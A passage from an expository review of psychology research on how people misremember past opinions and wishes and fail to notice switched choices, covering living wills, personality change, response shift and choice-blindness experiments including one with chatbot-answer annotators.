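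Both remedies were weak. With about a thousand people in the payment group, the prize was worth at most about ten cents per person. For the warning, participants guessed how many people in another study had underestimated their earlier answers, then saw a figure that could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, depending on which people the researchers had drawn at random. Someone who learned that only 10 percent had underestimated might reasonably have felt reassured. The warning also covered only underestimates, while vaccinated people tended to overestimate. A clear warning might do better, although most of the voters who read a clear explanation in January 2017 decided that it didn't apply to them.

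In the third study, 906 vaccinated Germans recalled their answers from 2021, and half of them could win 25 euros for accuracy. The researchers picked one of each eligible person's recalled answers at random and compared it with the original. An exact match guaranteed the prize, and larger errors lowered the chance of winning. Of those eligible, 64 percent won, so the average payment was 16 euros.

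Offering a payment large enough to be worth an effort improved recall, but most of the error remained. For the chance of infection, the upward push was 1.60 points without payment, and the offer reduced it by 0.38 points, or about a quarter. Across all six questions about the pandemic, the offer reduced the push and slightly increased the influence of people's original answers.

Paying people can't restore memories they have lost, so even a modest improvement means that some could give a better answer than they would have given unpaid. Without payment, they may have been too lazy to think back or may have preferred the answer that suited them. The remaining error may be due to real forgetting, or to a preference that 25 euros was not enough to overcome.

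Sprengholz and colleagues favour the explanation that people had a motive to misremember, but their test does little to separate motive from effort. They also asked participants what time of day they had completed the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to misremember. Payment raised the influence of the true answer by similar amounts, 0.09 for the time of day and 0.08 for the pandemic questions taken together. Only the second increase was statistically significant, at least partly because the researchers had about six times as many answers to the pandemic questions.

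### Wishes about dying

Misremembering whether one wanted doctors to keep one alive is more serious than misremembering how one felt about Ted Cruz. Many people sign an advance directive, a document that guides their medical care if they become unable to speak for themselves. One common kind, the living will, states which treatments they would want or refuse.

These wishes often change. In *Enough*, an essay arguing that living wills have failed, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) cite a combined analysis of 11 studies in which 29 percent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years. Some changes are temporary. In one study, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay, but had almost returned to their original wishes three to six months later.

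Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to be counted. Some of that instability is probably ordinary variation in people's answers.

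Teams led by Gready (2000) and Sharman (2008) studied whether people notice changes in their wishes about treatment. According to Grady and colleagues' summary, many people's wishes changed over the years, but most believed they had always wanted what they wanted now. This consistency bias affected their memory of wishes about a decision that could end a person's life.

Fagerlin and Schneider point out that people who do not realise their views have changed are less likely to amend their living wills. Suppose a man of 68 signs a form refusing a ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient. At 74 he would accept one for a few weeks if he had a fair chance of recovery, but he believes he has always thought so and sees no reason to revise the form. If he loses consciousness, the doctors will read what he wanted at 68, and he won't be able to tell them what he wants now.

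If a patient's wishes have changed without his noticing, he will sincerely say no when his doctor asks each year whether they have changed. The doctor would do better to ask what he wants now, without mentioning the form that records his earlier wishes, and then compare his answer with the form. This doesn't depend on his memory, and it keeps the old answer from influencing the new one. Murali and colleagues recommend relying less on recorded wishes and preparing patients and families to make decisions when they are needed. That helps while patients can still take part, but relatives who have to decide for an unconscious patient may misremember his wishes too.

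### What about values?

Researchers in these studies asked about politicians, policies, risks, working conditions and medical treatments, but almost never measured values. People can change their opinions on these subjects while their values stay the same. A Democrat who disliked Clinton in May and voted for her in November may have wanted the same kind of country all along. The man with the living will may have changed his mind about ventilators because he learned more about them, while caring about his independence as much as before.

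Markus's liberal–conservative scale comes closer, because a person's general political outlook affects many of their opinions. People's memories of their position on the scale were less dominated by their present views than their memories of specific issues were, which might mean that people keep better track of their broad commitments. But Lowenthal and Loewenstein report that Converse found some kinds of attitude to be much more stable than others. Someone whose position has hardly changed can seem to remember it well just by giving their present answer.

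Murali and colleagues describe patients' goals of care as broad aims, such as living longer or suffering less pain, that reflect core beliefs about living well. They found no difference between how often patients changed these goals and how often they changed their minds about particular treatments. That suggests broad aims are not necessarily more stable than the choices that depend on them, at least in seriously ill people. But the review did not examine whether the patients remembered their earlier goals. To test memory for values directly, researchers would have to ask people what matters most to them, wait until some of the answers had changed, and then ask those people to recall their original answers.

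## Why do remembered opinions drift towards present ones, and when do people see that they have changed?

In most of the surveys and experiments so far, people remembered their old opinions as closer to their present ones than to those they had actually held, and paying them to be accurate helped only a little. Psychologists have at least four explanations, which differ over whether people have to notice that their opinion has changed before they misremember the old one. This difference matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to believe a person who denies having changed their mind.

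### Inferring, smoothing over and pretending

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s, holds that people know their present attitudes and other inner states partly by inferring them from what they see themselves do. In Bem's view, when the inner evidence is weak, they are in much the same position as an onlooker. A student who has just written an essay against student control, apparently of her own free will, concludes that she must be rather sceptical of it. She feels no change because she never consulted her old opinion. If someone asks what she thought last week, she uses the same evidence and gets the same answer. The theory therefore predicts a recall weight near 1 and no discomfort, which is what Bem and McConnell's essay experiment seemed to show.

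Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with their conduct, and that they relieve it by changing a belief or their conduct. Goethals and Reckman applied this to memory. If people dislike knowing that they have been inconsistent, they can avoid the discomfort by misremembering their old opinion. Hessler and colleagues repeat Michael Ross and Michael Conway's objection that people would have to notice the change before it could bother them, and the people in these experiments mostly seem not to have noticed. A defender of the theory could reply that the discomfort need not be conscious, but that makes the theory much harder to test.

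The third explanation is impression management, in which people remember their old opinions but want to look consistent to others. If so, their errors should shrink when someone can check the answer, when they are paid for accuracy, or when they have not yet committed to a new opinion. Students who expected a check still made large errors, and students who recalled their old belief first were no more accurate than the rest. A prize of 25 euros reduced one of the errors by about a quarter. Hessler and colleagues add that students in most of these experiments don't know the purpose, and a student who thinks she is taking a memory test has more reason to be accurate than to be consistent. Impression management probably accounts for some of the drift, but not most of it.

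Choosing between self-perception and dissonance is harder. Greenwald, in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (1975), argued that experiments on attitudes alone could never settle the question. The two teams that gave essay writers reminders both reasoned that dissonance theory predicts more attitude change after a reminder, because the clash is plainer, and that self-perception theory predicts less, because the student has firmer inner evidence to go on. Yet one team's results favoured self-perception and the other's dissonance.

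Greenwald pointed out that each theory could just as well predict the opposite. Under dissonance theory, a reminder might commit people to their old opinion and make it harder to change. For self-perception theory, he imagined a priest, long known for opposing abortion, carrying a placard in favour of it. An onlooker would credit the priest with a stronger conviction than other marchers because his view had changed so much. Similarly, a student reminded of her old view might infer a more extreme new one. Because each theory can accommodate either result, neither result supports it much. Greenwald did allow that dissonance might be testable through bodily signs and other effects besides the opinions people report.

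### A choice the patients forgot

Both theories seem to require people to have some memory of what they did. People cannot infer an attitude from a choice, or feel uneasy about it, if they no longer know they made it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* with 12 patients with amnesia, whose brain damage left them barely able to form new conscious memories, and 12 healthy people of similar age.

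Everyone ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. A few minutes later, they chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair was the person's 4th and 10th favourites, and the other was their 6th and 12th. After another distraction, they ranked all 15 prints again.

Healthy people usually like a thing more after choosing it and like the rejected alternative less. The patients did too. On average, the prints they had chosen rose 1.13 places in their rankings and the prints they had rejected fell 1.20, a gap of 2.33 places, compared with 1.98 in the healthy group. Prints of the same rank in a second set, which involved no choice, barely moved. Yet when asked whether they had chosen or rejected a print, the patients were right 44 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 91 percent for the healthy group.

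So the patients can hardly have been justifying a choice they remembered, or trying to look consistent with it, when they ranked the prints again. But Lieberman and colleagues admit that the shift could have happened as the patients chose, while they still had the choice in mind. Either theory could explain that, since it would need only a few seconds of memory. In a second experiment, Harvard students who had to count tones while they chose and re-ranked showed the same shift (1.35 places, against 1.32 without counting), so the shift does not seem to take much deliberate thought.

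The memory scores are less reliable than they look. The patients recognised only about one each of the four prints that had been in the choice, and the 44 percent figure is based on those few prints.

In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen raised a more serious objection, to the method itself. A ranking measures liking imperfectly, and a choice provides more information about it. If someone ranks a print sixth and then picks it over one she ranked fourth, she probably liked it better than sixth all along, so it will tend to rise in her second ranking even if her taste never changed. In the patient experiment, people chose the lower-ranked pair 36 percent of the time, so this could easily have happened there. The comparison prints do not remove the problem, because people never made a choice that sorted them into liked and disliked.

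Lieberman and colleagues also did not ask the patients whether their taste had changed. If the shift was real, a changed attitude can persist after a person has forgotten everything about what changed it, so a patient asked to explain her new ranking could only have talked about the prints.

### Start from the present, then adjust

Ross set out the fourth explanation in full in 1989. He proposed that people reconstruct a past attitude in two steps. They start with what they think now, which is easy to find out. Then they ask whether they have reason to think they used to be different, and adjust their answer using a general belief about how stable such things are. Ross called these beliefs implicit theories, because people hold them without spelling them out. Most people assume that their opinions stay much the same and that training improves skills.

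The account is easy to write in the terms used so far. Let *e* be the change that people's own theory leads them to expect. If they have no direct memory of the old attitude at all, then

recalled = now − e

and the change they report, which is *now* minus *recalled*, is simply *e*. Substituting this into the definition of the recall weight gives

w = (now − e − then) / (now − then) = 1 − e / actual change

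The woman's rating of the plan to ban cars rose from 3 to 7, but the rating she recalls depends on how much she thinks it changed. If she assumes that her opinion of such things never changes, *e* is 0, she recalls a 7, and *w* is 1. If she thinks the summer's arguments may have raised her rating by a point, she recalls a 6, and *w* is 0.75. If she sees herself as a convert whose rating has risen five points, she recalls a 2, and *w* is −0.25.

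This pure version is too strong, because people do remember something. Among the 2016 voters, people's original ratings of Clinton predicted the ratings they remembered giving, even after controlling for their present ratings. People presumably use the theory to fill in what they don't remember. The theory also explains how they can misremember without feeling discomfort or wanting to deceive, since they have inferred their answer from a sensible but mistaken assumption.

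Assuming that opinions and personality are stable can lead to errors because both change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries.

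The Americans rated the five traits among the most stable things on the list, and extraversion as the most stable of all. But average extraversion is 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, a larger net change than in life satisfaction (0.51) or self-esteem (0.22), both of which people rated as more changeable. The fall averages about a hundredth of a standard deviation a year, too slow for anyone to feel. These results suggest that people who reason in Ross's way about their own personality would tend to start from too small an *e*. Wright and colleagues asked about people in general, though, so the results do not show that anyone misjudges their own past.

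### Remembering a worse self

Unlike a simple pull towards the present, Ross's account also predicts the opposite error. People who expect more change than they have undergone should remember their past as more different from the present than it was. In the classic study, reported in 1984, Conway and Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or its waiting list, and asked everyone to rate their skills before and after. The course did not improve academic performance, but the students who had taken it remembered their first ratings as lower than they were. Students on the waiting list made no such systematic error.

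The students presumably signed up because they expected such a course to work. Afterwards, they could not honestly claim to be brilliant at studying, but they could conclude that they must have been worse before. Dissonance theory can also explain this, since spending hours on a useless course conflicts with seeing oneself as sensible. Under either explanation, the students sincerely reported an improvement that was at least partly imaginary.

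People do something similar without taking a course. In *From chump to champ* (2001), Wilson and Ross reported six studies of how people judge their past selves. Participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones, even in a study where ratings made at the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their siblings and acquaintances over the same period. Wilson and Ross argue that people criticize their former selves because it is an easy way to feel good about their present ones. This requires a belief that people can improve, and those who think personal qualities are fixed do not criticize their distant past selves in this way.

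Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer an explanation of people's harsh judgments of their past selves that does not rely on vanity. They assume that good qualities are more common than bad ones and that bad qualities are more varied. The qualities two people share are therefore likely to be good, while those that set them apart are more likely to be bad. The same applies to one person at two ages, so someone who looks for differences from her 20-year-old self will find a disproportionate number of faults in her younger self. The comparison with siblings seems to favour Wilson and Ross's explanation, although people also know more about their own early failings than about a sibling's. *Change Over Time*, a student project, found no tendency to disparage past selves. But its participants looked back only three and a half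 months, which may be too short a time for people to become critical of who they were.

### Predictions of an election

In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) found that memories moved in both directions in the same study. They surveyed 243 American voters a week before the November 2024 presidential election and again a week after it, when they also asked the voters to recall their earlier answers.

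After their candidate won, Trump voters rated the election 2.14 points fairer on a seven-point scale than they had predicted. They remembered their prediction as 0.64 points fairer than it was. The recall weight *w*, which is the second figure divided by the first, is about 0.30. This is ordinary consistency bias, though weaker than in most earlier studies. Harris voters rated the election 0.63 points less fair than they had predicted, but remembered their prediction as 0.18 points fairer than it was. Their *w* is about −0.29, meaning they slightly exaggerated how far their view had fallen. According to the paper's summary, Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, but the detailed results show the reverse. The 0.18-point shift is so small that it may be due to chance.

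More surprisingly, both groups of voters remembered their predictions of who would win as more favourable to Harris than they had been, although they all knew by then that Trump had won. On a scale from 1 (definitely Harris) to 7 (definitely Trump), their average prediction was 4.03, almost exactly undecided, but afterwards they remembered it as 3.60. Hindsight bias, which usually makes people think they expected whatever happened, would have moved their memories towards Trump.

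Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that people use their present feelings as evidence of how they felt before. A Harris voter who is miserable a week after the election may conclude that she must have been hopeful beforehand, and a delighted Trump voter may conclude that he must have been worried. This would be Ross's second step, except that people would rely on an emotion instead of a theory. Boeltzig and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they offer it for others to test.

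Almost everyone correctly remembered which candidate they had wanted. Their average answer was 3.67 before the election and 3.66 when recalled. Like the voters of 2016, they remembered which side they had been on better than they remembered their other judgments.

### Do people notice changes in their own personality?

The evidence so far suggests that people are poor judges of their own past, but opinions on busing or spanking may be a hard test, because they can change in an afternoon and matter little to the person who holds them. Personality may be a fairer test, since it changes over years and other people can see the change too.

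*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* compared the changes people saw in themselves across the lifespan with the average changes found in a combined analysis of earlier studies. It used six traits, with extraversion split into social vitality (roughly, sociability) and social dominance (assertiveness). For four traits, people saw more change in the periods when the average change was larger. The slope of perceived change against measured change was 2.01 for emotional stability, 1.36 for social dominance, 1.15 for openness and 0.89 for social vitality. There was no reliable match for agreeableness (0.20) or conscientiousness (−0.54).

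People who judged how others change were right about the same four traits and wrong about the same two. For social vitality, the slope was again 0.89. We would expect these results if people inferred their own past from their beliefs about how people in general change. Estimates of people's height at age ten based on a growth chart would likewise be right on average but wrong for anyone who grew unusually early or late.

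A stricter test compares each person's perceived change with their measured change. Richard Robins and colleagues (2005) tested students as they entered college and again four years later, and asked them how much they thought they had changed. The students were moderately accurate, more so than the opinion experiments would suggest, but still made many errors.

Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020), in *Personality change*, compared the change in repeated ratings with the change that people reported when looking back, and concluded that their results supported using both. They also added reports from informants, who knew the participants well, and found that these contained information missing from the participants' own accounts.

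*Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* found strong agreement between 1,630 older adults and their informants about how the participants' traits had changed over three rounds of testing. Other studies, which followed new roommates for 15 weeks and newly-weds for two years, had inconsistent results. New roommates may be poor witnesses because few people's personalities change much in one term, and the roommates didn't know the student before then. Partners of several decades have a much easier job because they see larger changes.

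In a series of studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues (2013) asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past ten years than people ten years younger predicted for the next ten. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their present favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

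For personality, the average change people reported was close to what a separate long-running survey had measured, which suggests that people don't always deny having changed. But the averages can match even if the people who reported changing weren't the ones who had changed. Measured change also includes random variation in how people fill in a questionnaire, so some of the change that people seemed to perceive correctly never happened. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked about values, which few others have done, but they had no record of what their participants had valued ten years earlier.

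It is also easy for people to agree that they have changed over ten years, because nearly everyone believes that people grow up. Someone can sincerely say they have changed and still be wrong about every detail of how.

### When the measuring standard moves

All these comparisons treat the answer a person gave at the time as correct. A manufacturer can check a kitchen scale against a known weight, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that people who rate themselves have only their own standard to go by. If that standard changes, the same rating means something different. Health researchers call this response shift.

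*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the usual definition of response shift, in which people may use the scale more strictly or leniently, care about different things, or mean something different by the words. Suppose a woman judges her quality of life by her career at 40 and by her garden and grandchildren at 60. If she rates it 8 out of 10 both times, her ratings won't show this large change.

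Researchers often use a "then-test" to detect whether patients' standards have changed. After treatment, they ask patients to rate their earlier condition again, by today's standard. Suppose a man rates his knee at 60 out of 100 before surgery and at 80 afterwards, but now rates the old knee at 40. Perhaps his first rating was too generous because he had forgotten what a good knee feels like, and the operation gained him 40 points. Or he may assume that surgery works and have marked down the old knee to fit, as the students did with their study skills. In that case he gained only 20.

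Norman (2003), in *Hi! How are you?*, showed that which rating to trust depends on which theory is right. The rating made looking back is better if standards move, but the one made at the time is better if Ross is right. The ratings alone cannot show which theory is correct. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee ligament surgery patients, used the then-test but acknowledged that its results probably mix moved standards with faulty memory, and that there is no valid way to separate them. It counted only differences of at least 10 points out of 100, which filters out small errors of memory but not large ones.

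Response shift is a weaker explanation for the results of the opinion experiments. Bem and McConnell, and later Wolfe and Williams, asked students to reproduce the mark they had made, and a student who remembers marking a 2 can report a 2 whatever it would mean to her today. If she had forgotten the mark and was rating her old opinion afresh, a changed standard could still affect her answer. But it is hard to see how it could make students who had supported busing remember opposing it, since whether someone is for or against busing doesn't depend on how strictly they rate.

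When researchers study values, part of response shift is the change they want to know about. The woman with the garden now judges her life by different things, which is not a measurement error. If someone asked her whether her life was as good as ever, she could truthfully say yes. She might also say that her values were the same as ever, without having compared them. It would be better to ask her, at both ages, what she had in mind when she picked the number.

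### Marked and unmarked changes

If people mostly report the change they expect, their reports will be most accurate when their expectations are right. People can easily miss slow changes in things they believe to be fixed, such as the decline in extraversion, and quick changes that follow no obvious event. Writing an essay for an hour does not feel like something that would change a person's opinions. Bem and McConnell's students had only a week to forget their original opinion, and *w* was still about 1. The voters of 2024 had two weeks, and *w* was about 0.30 for Trump voters' predictions of fairness. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the lower *w* is that everyone knew there had been an election.

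A bigger change is not necessarily easier to notice. In the formula above, someone who expects one point of change and has moved by two has a *w* of 0.5. If she has moved by four and still expects one, her *w* is 0.75. A large change would be easier to report than a small one only if people had some sign of its size, such as an argument with an old friend who remembers what they used to say.

Some people may be better than others at remembering their old opinions. In Hessler and colleagues' experiment on television violence, students who remembered their old belief more accurately tended to be more interested in reading further articles on either side of the question (the correlation between memory error and interest was −0.26). Knowing that their minds can change might make new evidence seem more worth reading to them. Alternatively, curious students may take more care over everything, including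 memory tests.

Telling people that something may have changed them can distort their memories, even though it seems an obvious remedy. The students on the study-skills course knew what was supposed to have changed and when, but they remembered less accurately than the students still on the waiting list, who had no reason to expect any change and correctly reported none.

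## What happens when people are handed a choice they did not make?

Most of the people in the memory studies had at least a week to forget what they used to think. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, cut the delay to about two seconds. They asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly handed them the other one, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not object, and many gave reasons for choosing it. The team, mostly based at Lund University in Sweden, named this effect choice blindness.

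The trick also let the experimenters identify individual explanations that were false, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do. Nobody could tell which of the stocking shoppers had been swayed by position, so no single shopper's explanation could be proven false. But when someone explains why they chose a face they rejected seconds earlier, the experimenter knows that the explanation is wrong.

### The card trick

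The 120 participants, some of them students, thought the study was about attractiveness. In each of 15 rounds, the experimenter showed them photographs of two women, and they pointed to the one they preferred. In six rounds, they then had to pick up the chosen photograph and explain their choice while looking at it.

In three of those six trials, participants picked up a photograph of the woman they had not chosen. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He laid the photographs face down, slid the hidden card across the table and covered the real choice with his sleeve. A magician had coached the team. Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. Excluding them left 118 people and 354 switches.

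Participants immediately objected to 46 of the switches, or 13 percent. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign at the time that something seemed wrong as concurrent detection.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then said they had noticed something like it could look through their photographs and pick out the switched ones. Switches found only at this stage count as retrospective detections. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the switches, counting every kind of detection and including correct picks by people who also picked unswitched photographs. If the interview had ended when people were first asked whether anything was odd, there would have been only one retrospective detection. Some of the others may have been good guesses by people who now knew what to look for.

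Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and others took as long as they liked. Those given five seconds detected no more switches than those given two. People who set their own pace detected more, but even with the less similar faces they objected at once to no more than 27 percent of the switches.

People were no better at noticing the switch when the two women looked less alike. Independent raters had scored one set of pairs at 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and the other at 3.4. If people missed switches because they couldn't tell the women apart, they should have noticed more of them in the second set. But each set had only three switched pairs, so this was a rough test. In an earlier version on a computer, the team tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the faces both before choosing and while giving reasons, so they had not missed the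 switches simply by looking away.

### Once people are suspicious

Someone who catches one switch will probably watch for the next, so Johansson and colleagues recalculated the detection rate without the trials that followed each person's first detection. The new rate was significantly lower. In another of their computer versions, with five switches per person, the same correction lowered the rate from 32 to 20 percent.

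Correcting the detection rate by dropping each person's trials after their first detection can make it too low. Suppose one person catches all three switches and another misses all three. Together they catch three out of six, or 50 percent. The correction keeps one trial from the first person and three from the second, so the rate falls to 25 percent. If some people are simply more observant than others, the corrected rate gives too much weight to those who notice least.

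In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore. Their 32 participants objected immediately to 27 of 160 switches, or 17 percent. The best predictor of catching a switch was having caught one before. Even so, seven of the twelve people who objected at least once missed a later switch, and only one person objected to all five switches they were shown.

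These figures are per switch, and the results look different per person. When Taya and colleagues asked afterwards whether there had been any problems with the task, another 12 people reported the switches, bringing the total to 24 of the 32. When told that some participants had seen switched faces, 26 said they must have been in that group, though Taya and colleagues warn that some of them may have been guessing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 percent of 87 adolescents detected a switch at once, while the retrospective rate was above 50 percent. Some people who report a switch only afterwards may have noticed it at the time and kept quiet out of politeness.

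### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson and colleagues found almost no signs that people struggle to explain a choice they didn't make, such as shorter or vaguer explanations, more hesitation or nervous laughter. Reasons for switched faces averaged 38 characters and reasons for real choices 33, which was not a reliable difference. Three raters, who did not know which reasons were which, scored them from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ either. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, as when one man laughed and said, "Why did I choose her? She looks very masculine!", but they did so in only about 5 percent of cases.

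A reason of 38 characters is only about seven words, which leaves little room for differences to show. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a follow-up with 80 people in which the experimenter encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. The team compared 30 features of their speech, such as pauses and words expressing uncertainty. Only two differed between real and switched choices, about what chance would produce. Using the same methods, the team found large differences between men and women, so the methods could detect differences.

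The content of the reasons is more revealing than their style. In the 2005 experiment, 13 percent of the reasons people gave after a switch applied only to the face they had been handed. One man said, "I like earrings!", but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Another 11 percent applied only to the original choice. A woman holding a picture of a solemn face said she had chosen it "because she was smiling".

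The man was confabulating, since earrings cannot have been his reason. The woman had apparently remembered her real reason but failed to see that it did not fit the picture in front of her. So people can miss a switch even when they remember why they made their choice. The remaining three quarters of the reasons, such as a nicely shaped face or "I don't know", could have applied to either picture.

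Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people may also confabulate reasons for choices they did make, since these reasons look so similar to the ones they give for choices they didn't make. The similarity doesn't show this, because a sincere person who is mistaken often sounds just like one who is right. We can't tell from the content of the reasons either, because in an ordinary round people are holding the face they chose, so any reason that fits the face in their hand also fits their choice.

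### "I would have noticed"

Before revealing that some of the faces participants chose had been secretly switched, the interviewer described an experiment that used the same trick and asked those who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice. Of those who had missed every switch, 84 percent said they would. The team called this "choice blindness blindness".

Many of these participants were surprised when told about the switches, and some did not believe it at first. Johansson argues that this makes concealment unlikely, because anyone who had noticed the switches would have had to predict confidently that they would notice one, and then fake surprise. This is a good argument about the participants who were visibly surprised, but "many" doesn't specify how many there were, and their surprise is little evidence about the rest.

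The 84 percent also fits Ross's account of how people judge whether they have changed. People who expect a switch to be obvious will take not noticing one as evidence that nothing has happened. Their confidence makes them less likely to check.

### Jam and tea

Faces might be a special case, since people find them hard to describe. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested taste and smell instead. They set up a stall in a Lund supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell.

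Each trick jar was two small jars glued together at the bottom, with a lid at each end and a different jam or tea in each half. After a shopper had tried a sample, one experimenter asked how much they liked it while the other closed the jar and quietly turned it over. When shoppers tried their favourite again, they got the one they had rejected. Each shopper met only one switch, either the jam or the tea, so an earlier switch could not make them suspicious.

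Shoppers objected at once to 14.4 percent of the jam switches and 13.8 percent of the tea switches, and reported another 6 or 7 percent at the end. Hall and colleagues also counted as detected the roughly 12 percent of switches after which the shopper said the sample seemed, for example, stronger or sweeter the second time, without realising that it was a different product. This generous count brought the totals to 33.3 percent for jam and 32.2 percent for tea.

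Similarity mattered here, unlike in the experiment with faces. Shoppers detected more switches between the least similar products than between the most similar. But even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between a tea that smelled of mango and one that smelled of Pernod, an aniseed spirit, they objected at once no more than a fifth of the time.

Shoppers said the two products were easy to tell apart, with average ratings of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Hall and colleagues conclude that people could clearly taste or smell the difference and still missed the switch. Shoppers probably could tell the difference, but catching a switch also requires remembering which flavour was in which jar. After tasting two unlabelled jams in quick succession, a shopper may know that she preferred the one in the red jar but no longer be sure what it tasted like.

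Half of the shoppers were promised their chosen product as a gift, which Hall and colleagues expected to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers with a gift detected 19.6 percent of switches, compared with 46.3 percent for the others. Perhaps people are less inclined to complain about something they are getting for free. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that some of the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed a switch when they hadn't. Under either explanation, the detection rate depends partly on what people are willing to say.

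Choosing a free packet of tea also has low stakes. Hall and colleagues admit that anyone would notice if a stranger replaced their new spouse at the altar.

### Judging a chatbot's answers

Written answers ought to be easier to keep track of than faces or flavours, because a reader can point to particular words. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a task that companies use to train the language models behind chatbots. Annotators read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the company trains its model to write more answers like the ones they chose.

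Wu paid 50 people, recruited online, to make 20 such comparisons each. In four of them, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. People detected 18 of the 200 switches, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link with the planet Venus, rejecting another that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. When shown the rejected answer as their own choice, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

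The 9 percent probably understates how many people noticed. Wu counted a detection only if the person's typed reason made clear that they had not selected the answer shown. A complaint that the answer was poor did not count, though it might have come from someone who was puzzled to see it there. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the switches. Including the eleven who had objected at least once, 20 of the 50 people (40 percent) showed some awareness.

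Wu also used language models to sort the reasons people gave by which answer they matched, and checked the results by hand. After a switch, 34.5 percent of the reasons matched the answer the person had chosen, and 21 percent matched the one shown in its place. Another 35.5 percent were too vague to match to either, like "Good response. I like it".

Wu suggests that people whose reasons matched their real choice had detected the switch without being aware of it. A more mundane explanation is that they had already decided what to write and typed it without reading the new page. If so, they missed the switch because they were in a hurry, and the result is weak evidence about how well people know their own choices.

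Many of the preferences were probably weak as well. Participants agreed with earlier annotators' choices only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The experiment doesn't show that companies' annotation data are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody switches the answers, and the company records each choice when the annotator makes it.

### Does a missed switch change what people like?

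People who miss a switch are wrong about what they chose a few seconds ago, but their attitudes need not have changed. The man who praised the earrings may still have preferred the woman he had chosen and would have picked her again. Or he may have talked himself into preferring the woman in the photo he was handed, in which case he was right about his present taste but blind to the change in it. The original experiment cannot show which happened because participants did not choose again.

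In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used the card trick on 40 people and then showed them all the pairs a second time. People again picked the face they had first chosen 93 percent of the time when there had been no switch, and 57 percent of the time when there had. When they had not detected the switch, they did so 44 percent of the time.

The 44 percent probably exaggerates the effect. People may be more likely to detect a switch when they strongly prefer one face, so the undetected switches would include more of the pairs they hardly cared about. The 57 percent avoids this problem because it includes every switch. The 44 percent also represents only 35 of 80 choices, which is not clearly different from chance. People seem to have lost their original preference more often than they acquired the opposite one.

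The switch also affected the ratings people gave each face separately at the end. They rated the face they had really chosen 1.2 points out of 10 above its rival when there had been no switch, but only 0.2 points above it when there had. This suggests that they did not pick a face the second time just because they believed they had picked it the first time.

Looking at the rejected face for longer does not seem to explain the change. In a second experiment, some people held the rejected photograph for ten seconds with no pretence that they had chosen it, and 78 percent of their second choices matched the first, compared with 62 percent after a switch.

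Taya and colleagues found a smaller effect, and it did not last. About six minutes after choosing, people still rated the face they had really chosen as more attractive than its rival. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations when the faces had been switched and 0.68 when people had not been asked to explain their choice. When they rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were nearly identical, at 0.55 and 0.54.

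So a missed switch can shift people's tastes, at least for a few minutes. But neither team asked the participants whether their tastes had changed, so nobody knows whether they would have denied it.

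## Will people defend moral and political views they never expressed, and do the views last?

Most people care little about which jam or stranger's face they prefer. Moral and political opinions should be harder to switch, because people argue about them, vote on them and often think of them as part of who they are. The Lund team tested this by secretly changing people's survey answers and asking them to explain the answers they had never given.

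### A survey with a sticky back

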